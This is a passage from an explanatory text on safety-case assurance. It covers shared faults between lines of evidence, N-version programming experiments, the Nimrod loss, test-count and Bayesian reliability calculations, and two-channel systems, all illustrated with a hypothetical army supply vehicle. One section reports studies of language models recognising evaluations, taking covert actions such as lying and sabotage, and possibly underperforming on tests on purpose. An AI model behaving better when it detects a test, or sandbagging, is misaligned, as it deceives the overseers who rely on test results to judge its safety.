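Track trials and a simulation can share more than a scenario list. Two teams can work in different buildings with different equipment and still repeat the same mistake because both got it from the same source. Assessors have to find out where such mistakes could enter before they can calculate how much confidence a second line of evidence adds.

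### How evidence comes to share a fault

Suppose the supply vehicle's specification defines a person as somebody standing, walking or kneeling. The trials team orders dummies in those three postures, the simulation team programs the same three, and the design analysts check that the training images include them all. Every team follows the specification correctly, so more careful work by any of them would not reveal what the vehicle does when a soldier is asleep on the track.

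A hazard list can have the same effect, because engineers use it to decide what to investigate. If the list covers people in front of the vehicle but not people behind it, the trials, the simulation and the design analysis will probably all leave out reversing.

Suppose the scenario list behind both the 4,602 track encounters and the million simulated ones omits camouflage nets. If one encounter in 500 in the field involves somebody under a net, and the vehicle fails to detect all of them, neither set of tests can reveal the problem. The field record can, because its encounters came from soldiers' ordinary work. If that unit used nets as often as the rest of the army, its 900 encounters would include about two people under nets, and the chance of at least one is over 80%. The supervising soldier pressed the stop button twice. That may be a coincidence, but the developer should look at those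 two recordings before paying for another million simulated encounters.

Tools can do more damage, because one tool may affect both the system and the evidence about it. Suppose the developer uses the same program to outline people in the training images and to score the trial recordings. If the program overlooks people under nets, the network never learns to recognise them, and the scoring never counts them as missed. The error therefore makes the vehicle more dangerous without making its trial results look worse.

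*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing and debugging several versions of a program makes each version more reliable but can also make the versions less diverse. If every version has passed the same tests, any faults left in them are ones those tests miss.

A common supplier may be less obvious. One company might have supplied both the dummies and the computer-generated people, and modelled them on scans of the same 50 young men.

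A shared way of thinking is harder still to find because nobody writes it down. Engineers who drive to work may assume that pedestrians want drivers to see them, but soldiers often try not to be seen. Even very large and competitive communities have this problem. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff on more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world checked each other's work, yet they still overestimated the accuracy of their measurements.

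### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A project usually produces one safety case, so nobody can count how often its lines of evidence would fail together. Programs are easier to study because researchers can run many of them on the same inputs.

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a three-version system should fail far less often than any single version.

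Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption, and published the full results in a journal in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Most were graduate students, and the rest were undergraduates in their final years. They tested their own work, and each version then had to pass 200 typical inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more inputs generated to resemble real use.

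The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more programs failed together. If programs with that average failure rate had failed independently, this would have happened on about 170 inputs at most. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failure at the 99% confidence level.

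Voting still helped. Systems of three versions failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, a rate roughly 18 times lower than that of the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been nearly 500 times lower. An engineer who multiplied the separate failure rates would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the investigators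 in the UCLA study that supposedly contradicted theirs had counted identical faults but had not tested for independence. Different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input.

NASA then led an experiment with 20 versions, using methods close to those the critics favoured, and again found that failures were not independent. According to the figures in the reply, systems of three failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000, about twice the rate expected if equally reliable versions failed independently. The dependence was much weaker in NASA's experiment than in the earlier one, so an assessor can't take a correction factor from either and use it elsewhere. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem their students had programmed.

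More testing may not remove shared faults either. In a study of eight versions of a program, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest this is because people who design tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

The critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and a voter could have detected the disagreement. The objection matters more for the supply vehicle, which can stop when its sensors disagree, than for an aircraft's flight controls, which have to keep working. It also matters for a safety case, because if the trials and the simulation give different answers, the army can delay its decision until somebody finds out why.

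Engineers can't solve this problem by demonstrating independence for each new system. Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million demands. Confirming that rate would take hundreds of millions of demands, and a team that could run that many could measure the pair's failure rate directly, without assuming independence.

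Cost once discouraged such experiments too, since 27 versions cost about 27 times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs cheap enough that people are again experimenting with many versions. But if one model writes all of them, the versions may be more alike than the 27 students' programs were.

### Why some inputs defeat everyone

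The students' programs could fail together without any copying. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how this can happen even when programmers never meet.

They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it. It measures how hard that input is. A project picks two programmers at random, so on any particular input their failures are independent, and both programs fail with probability θ(*x*)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the overall rates are averages across all the inputs in use:

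chance that one program fails = mean of θ

chance that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, the probability of two failing together would be only (mean of θ)². Eckhardt and Lee conclude that programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard, because only then is the variance of θ zero. Real inputs are rarely equally hard.

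Suppose many companies could have built the supply vehicle's network, and the army buys two. The average network misses one person in 10,000 in both columns below:

| | All encounters equally hard | A few encounters much harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of networks that miss the person | 1 in 10,000 on every encounter | 1 in 10 on one encounter in 1,000, and none on the rest |
| One network misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
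| Both networks miss | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The companies worked separately in both columns, but joint failures are 1,000 times more common in the right-hand column. If one network misses in that column, the encounter is a hard one, so the chance that the other network also misses rises to one in ten.

A majority vote fails more often than a single program on the hardest inputs, where most programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a vote among three of them fails 65% of the time, and a vote among eleven fails 75% of the time. So an assessor can't assume that a larger panel of experts is safer if most experts would misjudge the question.

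Dissimilar faults can cause a joint failure. Knight and Leveson were puzzled by joint failures that came from unrelated parts of the programs, until they realised that the same inputs triggered the faults. On the supply vehicle, the network might miss a crouching person because few training images showed one, while the laser scanner's software discards low objects as bumps in the ground. A reviewer comparing the two faults would see no connection between them, although both would endanger the same person.

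Sometimes a small change in the input avoids a failure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which Paul Ammann and John Knight slightly altered inputs that had made the students' programs fail, then ran the programs again. Depending on the fault, the program failed again anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. A second photograph taken a moment later might therefore help the supply vehicle detect a person it missed because of glare on the lens, but it would probably not help it detect a person under a net.

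### From programs to arguments

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that separate lines of evidence are independent, because some systems are hard for everyone to assess. They adapt this argument from Eckhardt and Lee, who reasoned that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

The comparison is a reason to doubt that lines of evidence are independent, but it doesn't show how often they fail together. Knight and Leveson could estimate how hard each input was by counting how many of 27 programs failed on it. Doing the same for safety arguments would require many teams to assess the same systems, and someone would then have to find out which systems were unsafe. The supply vehicle has only one set of track trials and one simulation.

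Arguments also differ from the students' programs in a more hopeful way. The students all did the same kind of work, whereas a proof and a set of tests are different kinds of evidence. In 1989, Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

chance that both fail = mean of θ for A × mean of θ for B + covariance of the two

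The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and both methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, tests might almost never trigger a rare timing fault in the supply vehicle's brake controller, while a proof of the controller would expose it. Tests with real people can reveal that the specification is wrong, which the proof cannot do.

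Bloomfield and Littlewood note that engineers generally distrust claims of negative dependence between programs. They ask whether such claims about arguments deserve less suspicion, since people may understand the weaknesses of an argument better than those of a program. That seems reasonable for known weaknesses, but in an unfamiliar system the weaknesses nobody has thought of may matter more, and a team cannot design its second line of evidence around them.

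### Three organisations and one safety case

Safety cases often rely on a different kind of separation, in which one organisation does the work and another checks it. The loss of the Nimrod over Afghanistan shows that this separation can achieve very little.

On 2 September 2006, the aircraft, XV230, caught fire on a routine mission and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, gives the cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had been there for years. Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations had worked on a safety case that should have found it. His official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined what each of them did:

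| Organisation | Its part in the safety case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer | Identified and assessed the hazards | Left many hazards "Open" or "Unclassified" and did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Managed the work as the customer, then dealt with the remaining hazards | Did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and rated the fire risk as tolerable |
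| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Advised the project team independently | Did not read the reports, but signed off the work |

According to the Review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes another finding, that the Ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

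The project formally had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, each with a different employer, but everyone relied on BAE Systems' examination of the aircraft. A reviewer who approves a report without reading it would approve a bad one just as readily, so the approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds no confidence. It can even do harm if it makes the others overconfident.

The organisations also shared a belief that the Nimrod was safe. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the Nimrod Review on a "widespread assumption" that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those years were real evidence, but about a younger aircraft, which at first could not refuel in the air. People who already believe that an aircraft is safe have little reason to examine a pipe closely, whichever organisation they work for.

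Separate employers do protect against some shared errors. An outside adviser is freer to report bad news and may bring experience of other aircraft. But a BAE Systems engineer who had traced the hot pipe through a real Nimrod and compared its position with the records of fuel leaks could have provided better evidence than an outside company that relied on BAE Systems' account. The army should therefore ask what the supply vehicle's independent reviewer will examine directly, as well as who pays the reviewer.

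### When the system recognises the test

Tests of language models assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it, which engineers rarely had to consider for older systems. A developer might combine standard test questions, simulated office tasks and attempts by outside experts to provoke bad behaviour. If the model can recognise all three as tests and behaves better when it does, all three results will be too favourable, however different the tests look, and a fourth behavioural test will not correct them.

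In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a human comparison group. This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they then behave differently.

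In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly sabotaging a task. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied whether the reasoning treated the situation as a test, covert actions became rarer if it did and more common if it did not. They therefore could not rule out that the fall came partly from the models recognising tests.

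In Apollo Research's preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the model often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The same problem affects any safety case that depends on a model doing badly in tests, as Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro partly did. An assessor has to ask whether the model could have recognised the tests and done badly on purpose, although the ability to recognise tests is not evidence that it did so.

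These experiments all examined language models, whereas the supply vehicle's network finds people in images. That network might still perform better on the proving ground than in service, but for ordinary reasons, such as cleaner tracks and simpler backgrounds, that a field trial can reveal.

### Finding what the lines share

Teams can look for shared errors before they calculate anything. They write down what each line of evidence assumes, in enough detail that somebody could prove it wrong, and then mark which lines depend on each assumption. For the supply vehicle, part of the result might look like this:

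| Assumption | Track trials | Simulation | Design analysis | Field record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario list includes every important kind of encounter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The network responds to artificial people as it does to real ones | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The specification defines "person" correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The software is the version that will go into service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
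| The army will use the vehicle where the developer expects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simulation depends on every assumption in the table that the track trials depend on, so it gives little protection if the trials are misleading. The field record avoids three of the assumptions, so another 900 supervised encounters may be worth more than another million simulated ones. All four lines of evidence assume that the army will use the vehicle in places like those in the trials. The developer can't check this by comparing results, but the army can restrict the vehicle to such places and require a new assessment before using it elsewhere.

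A table like this contains only the assumptions that the team noticed. The team can find more by asking people to challenge the case. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* named "defeaters" among their most common methods. A defeater is a specific doubt about a claim or its evidence, which the team records in the case and then has to resolve. One for the supply vehicle might be that everybody who wrote scenarios works for the developer. Researchers disagree about how much resolving a defeater should raise confidence in the argument. Some hold that it only restores the confidence they had before the doubt was raised, while others would be more confident than before because the team looked for problems.

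Engineers can also plant faults to measure how often two lines of evidence miss the same ones. They could train 20 deliberately flawed networks, leaving a different kind of person or scene out of the training images each time, and put them through both the trials and the simulation. Suppose 4 networks pass the trials and 4 pass the simulation. If the misses were unrelated, about one network would pass both. If the same 4 pass both, the two lines share a weakness and the team knows where to look. The method works only for flaws that people think to plant, so outsiders should choose some of them.

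Keeping teams apart prevents some shared errors but makes others harder to correct. Airbus used separately developed software on the A320 and its successors. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because, as Littlewood and colleagues report, it would have restricted conversation between software engineers and system engineers, which often reveals wrong requirements. Separate teams still have indirect contact, because a manager who corrects the specification after one team's complaint sends the correction to everyone. The supply vehicle's trials and simulation teams could write their scenario lists separately, then compare them to find scenarios that one team missed.

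The most useful extra evidence often comes from a test whose result would change if the shared assumption were false. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and to limit pollution fully only during it. Repeating the test in other laboratories would have given the same reassuring figures. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting the cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. Similarly, the army could send the supply vehicle to a unit that has never met the developer, keep the supervising soldier, and ask the unit to place dummies wherever its own people would normally sit, sleep or hide.

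## How much can testing show about a new system, and what can prior analysis add?

The army learns more from each encounter when it sends the supply vehicle to an unfamiliar unit, but it still has to decide how many encounters to stage.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the vehicle fails on any one encounter with probability *p*. It gets through one encounter safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* separate encounters with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants so many encounters that a vehicle at the limit of the claim, or worse, would probably fail at least once. For 95% confidence, such a vehicle should have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect record. If *C* is the required confidence and ln is the natural logarithm:

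(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

Since −ln(0.05) is about 3 and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, the team can simply divide 3 by the failure probability for 95% confidence, or 4.6 for 99%. The exact numbers are:

| Claim: the vehicle fails on at most | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 encounter in 100 | 299 | 459 |
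| 1 encounter in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 encounter in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 encounter in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

"Confidence" has a slightly different meaning in this table, where it describes how unlikely a perfect record would be if the vehicle missed its target. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, stress that this differs from the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor began by treating every failure probability as equally likely, the two calculations differ by a single trial.

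A good vehicle can easily fail such a test. One that fails once in 50,000 encounters has a 40% chance of completing all 46,050 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than once in about 437,000 encounters. The team could plan from the start to tolerate one failure, but it would then need about 66,400 encounters for the same 99% confidence.

### What the calculation assumes

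Like the 37% for the track trials, these counts hold only if the trials match real use, one trial's result doesn't affect the next, and nobody misses a failure or changes the system.

If the track instruments detect only half of all failures, the team needs twice as many trials for the same claim. Failures are harder to judge in the field, where people intervene. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation that may be wrong. The same applies to the two occasions when the soldier stopped the supply vehicle.

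Salako and Muhammad also find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that record failures but not their type, even when the assessors try to be cautious. Four failures in such a log might mean that the vehicle braked for four bushes or that it failed to brake for four people.

Repeated trials may also be too similar to add much evidence. Five hundred encounters with one dummy, in one place on one afternoon, may reveal little more than the first few did. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models this problem for autonomous vehicles and shows that observing some failures can allow confidence to keep growing towards certainty. This is probably because scattered failures show that the trials differ, whereas a perfect record might mean only that each trial repeated the one before.

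When a system moves to a new environment, its earlier tests no longer match real use, but the team can sometimes correct this with more testing. Suppose the vehicle has completed 46,050 encounters in summer, and the army then moves it to a place where 5% of encounters happen in snow. If the software is unchanged, about 2,400 failure-free encounters in snow would bring snow to 5% of the test record and keep confidence at 99%. This works only if the team knows that snow is the relevant difference and how common it will be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software, so a reliability figure from one environment could not be converted to another.

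Software updates are a bigger problem, because when engineers retrain the network to recognise people under nets, they change the numbers that determine its response to every scene. The network may then become worse at recognising people at dusk, so without some further argument, the count of failure-free encounters goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

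Engineers can instead extrapolate from the trend, using a reliability growth model that predicts the time to the next failure from the times between earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fix removes less of the risk.

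Zhao and colleagues applied several such models to 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars, during which control passed to a human driver 528 times. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next handover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend using these models to plan tests but not to decide whether a car is safe, because the latest update may have broken the trend and the models can't reflect that until another failure occurs. Salako and Muhammad summarise more recent work that lets an assessor keep some of the confidence gained before an update, if the assessor can justify assuming that the update was an improvement.

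### Very low failure rates

Testing could feasibly show whether the supply vehicle meets its target. Its fleet would have 20,000 encounters a year, so 46,050 supervised encounters would take a little over two years if nobody changed the software. Littlewood and Strigini examined far stricter targets, including one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliner systems and one failure per trillion hours for a processor on urban trains.

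Long service in large fleets helps justify such a strict figure for airliners. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, one system that just met the figure would still have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems. But to support the figure with 99% confidence, operators would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft more than 500 years of flying day and night.

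Littlewood and Strigini also considered growth models, analysis of the system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice. They concluded that even a combination of these could not validate such levels for complex software. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about experiments on life-critical software.

A failure-free record is also weak evidence that an equally long future period will be failure-free. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, and then sees 4,602 encounters without a failure, should give only a 50% chance that the next 4,602 will also be failure-free.

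In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues report its figures. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles.

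Fleets have since covered a good part of the smaller distance. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. If there had been no deaths, that distance would give about 75% confidence that its cars match the human rate. But people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Few people would blame the Waymo, but an assessor needs a rule for such cases before counting. Waymo has also updated its software many times and driven mostly in a few cities, while the human figure covers the whole country. The mileage is much stronger evidence about less severe crashes, which happen often enough to estimate their rate.

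Bishop, lead author on the 2011 paper, argues elsewhere that operators can justify higher levels of safety than testing alone supports. Something outside the software may prevent a failure from becoming an accident, and engineers correct the software after failures in service, which limits how often each fault can cause an accident. The argument is reasonable when most failures are harmless and quickly noticed, but weaker if the first failure could kill somebody. It also depends on the fixes not introducing new faults.

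### Starting from a partial belief

The trial counts in the table do not reflect anything engineers learned before testing. Engineers can use Bayes' theorem to include that knowledge, but they normally need a complete prior, meaning a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Few experts can supply one. If the trials produce few or no failures, details invented to complete the prior can determine the answer.

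Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues helped to develop, requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below a certain figure. Infinitely many complete priors fit that belief, so the assessor calculates which one gives the worst result after the trials and uses that result.

The most pessimistic prior before testing may not be the most pessimistic one afterwards. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle is perfect and gives the other 10% to the possibility that it fails every time. A single success rules out the second possibility and leaves the assessor certain that the vehicle is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, therefore warn against choosing a prior just because it looks pessimistic. Which prior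 is worst depends on how many trials the system has passed and what the assessor wants to predict.

Bishop and colleagues calculate the chance that a system fails on the next demand. Without test results, an expert who is 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 2,000 demands must allow for a failure chance of about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, this falls to about 1 in 1,750. It never falls below 1 in 2,000, because the most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts the whole 99% at that limit. An expert who also gives some probability to the system being perfect can eventually reach a lower figure.

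Zhao and colleagues extended the method to confidence in a claim about autonomous vehicles, including vehicles that sometimes fail. For the supply vehicle, suppose analysis gives the assessor 90% confidence, before any trials, that the failure probability is effectively zero. The claim is still that it is at most one in 10,000. The worst prior places the remaining 10% on a vehicle just above that limit, because a much worse vehicle would soon reveal itself. If θ is the starting confidence, then after *n* trials without a failure:

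confidence in the claim = θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The number of trials is easiest to find from the odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 and wants 99 to 1, so the trials must multiply the odds by 11. They do so when a vehicle just above the limit would have only a 1 in 11 chance of a perfect record. Solving 0.9999ⁿ = 1/11 gives about 24,000 trials, roughly half the number that the assessor would need without the analysis. A weaker starting belief quickly uses up the saving:

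| Starting confidence that the failure probability is effectively zero | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 16,500 |
| 90% | 24,000 |
| 80% | 32,100 |
| 50% | 45,900 |
| 10% | 67,900 |

At 50% prior confidence, the analysis saves almost no trials. At 10%, the assessor needs more trials than the ordinary calculation requires, because the method assigns the remaining 90% probability to the vehicle only just missing the target.

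The belief can also be weaker because it sets a looser limit on the failure rate. If the assessor is still 90% confident, but only that the vehicle fails at most once in 100,000 encounters, the number of trials rises to about 26,600. If the limit is one in 20,000, it rises to about 48,000, more than the ordinary calculation requires. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the vehicle meets its target of one in 10,000, no number of successful trials can raise the conservative confidence above 90%.

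Engineers would gain much more from showing that any faulty vehicle must fail at least once in 1,000 encounters, because about 2,400 trials would then be enough. Strigini and Povyakalo discuss earlier proposals of this kind but doubt that anyone can usually demonstrate such a minimum failure rate, because a fault may affect only very rare inputs.

Zhao and colleagues' road figures follow the same pattern. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that driverless cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, compared with 275 million in RAND's calculation. The method is more practical for modest targets. For a robot that inspects offshore equipment and is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, strong prior confidence reduces the requirement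 to fewer than 1,000 miles.

Under this method, a failure can greatly reduce confidence. If the starting belief is that the supply vehicle never fails, one failure refutes it and the conservative confidence in the target falls to zero. Further successes can't restore that confidence unless the assessor justifies a new starting belief with a good reason other than wanting to save the safety case.

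### Where the starting confidence comes from

The assessor has to get the 90% from design analysis, proofs or experience with similar systems, because taking it from the trials would count them twice. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can estimate a complete set of probabilities for software failure. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do, but an expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

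Strigini and Povyakalo think it may be easier to justify a probability that simple software has no dangerous faults. A developer might have used the same process on several similar products that nobody has found to be faulty, or there might be data on the proportion of faults that a certain kind of checking catches. Neither argument is secure, because a long record without failures doesn't prove that the old products had no faults, and the new one may differ from them in an important way.

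Such a claim has two advantages if the assessor can support it. It remains true when some situations become more or less frequent, as long as no new ones arise, because fault-free software has no faults to trigger. It also supports longer-term predictions. Suppose an assessor starts with 50% confidence that a system is fault-free, and the system then runs for a year without failing. Under Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, the chance of another year without failure is at least 83% if use stays constant. With 90% confidence at the start, it is at least 97%.

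But nobody should claim that the supply vehicle's network is fault-free. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* says that autonomous vehicle software in general can't be expected to be fault-free, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex job. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the conservative method and notes that relatively high starting confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. Zhao and colleagues consider justifying high enough starting confidence for road vehicles an unsolved problem. They think part of the answer is simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods.

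### Two channels, one of them simple

The hardware backup at Sizewell B was such a subsystem. The main protection software had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be perfect, but the backup was simple enough that it might have had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the full reasoning behind Rushby's multiplication for an aircraft channel and its monitor. They start with a pair like Sizewell B's, in which either channel can make the plant safe.

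Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A fails on a given demand with probability *p*A. B has a probability *p*B of being imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

- If B is perfect, the pair never fails, so it can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
- Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does.
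- Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. If the assessor knows *p*A and *p*B, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on this particular demand.

The chance that the pair fails is therefore no more than *p*A × *p*B.

The third step doesn't work for two ordinary channels, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands. The assessor would need to know how strong that tendency is, and testing each channel separately doesn't show this. Perfection avoids the problem because a perfect channel handles every demand correctly, including the difficult ones.

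In practice nobody knows *p*A or *p*B exactly, and beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so become less sure of B. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by reserving a probability *C* for mistakes common to both channels, and they assume that any such mistake makes the pair fail every time:

chance that the pair fails ≤ *C* + *p*A × *p*B

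In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1% chance of being imperfect and *C* is one in 100,000. Multiplying the first two figures and adding *C* gives about one failure in 50,000 demands, half of it from *C*. Even if better channels reduced the product to one in 100 million, the total would still be about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby's value for *C* is an informed convention, based on the limits that British assessors place on such claims. They acknowledge that nobody has experience of estimating the probability that a channel is imperfect.

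An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 shows what *C* has to cover. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer did not act on that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had made a mistake about how to judge whether a fuel computer was working properly, and this mistake disabled both the pumping and the warning. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want monitors to check the claims in the safety case, such as that each tank has enough fuel, instead of the detailed requirements for each component.

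Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a way to avoid assuming that beliefs about the two channels are independent. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that *p*B is below one in 10,000, can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. This works because the combined claim can be false only if at least one of the separate claims is false.

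Suppose the supply vehicle's developer adds a simple radar that stops the vehicle for any obstacle. The 4,602 track encounters give 99% confidence that the network misses at most one person in 1,000. If the assessor is also 95% confident that the radar channel has no more than a 10% chance of being imperfect, the assessor can be at least 94% confident that the pair meets the target of one in 10,000, compared with 37% from the track trials alone.

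The assessor would still have to defend the figures for the radar. A "perfect" radar would detect every person, including someone lying in a rut, while the vehicle still has room to stop. A proof of the radar's software can't establish that. A radar sensitive enough to detect everyone may also stop the vehicle for tall grass. Littlewood and Rushby analyse unnecessary actions separately because either channel can cause one, so adding a channel makes them more common. On a supply track under fire, an unnecessary stop could be as dangerous as a missed one, and soldiers who tire of the stops may switch the radar off.

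## Can the confidence in a whole safety case be calculated?

Even with a radar, the emergency stop is only one part of the supply vehicle's safety case. The army also needs to know that the vehicle won't roll away when parked, that its batteries won't catch fire and that nobody can take over its radio link. An assessor may have a confidence figure for each of several hundred claims, and the official who has to decide will want one figure for the claim at the top.

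### Claims that are all needed

Suppose the top claim rests on ten subclaims, one for each hazard, and is true only if all ten are true. The assessor has 99% confidence in each. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90.4%.

The assessor can avoid assuming independence by adding the ten 1% doubts. If the subclaims together guarantee the top claim, the top claim can be false only when at least one subclaim is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the ten doubts, because the sum counts any case with two false subclaims twice. The doubt in the top claim is therefore at most 10%, however the subclaims are related. It would be 1% if all ten were always true or false together, so the confidence lies between 90% and 99%.

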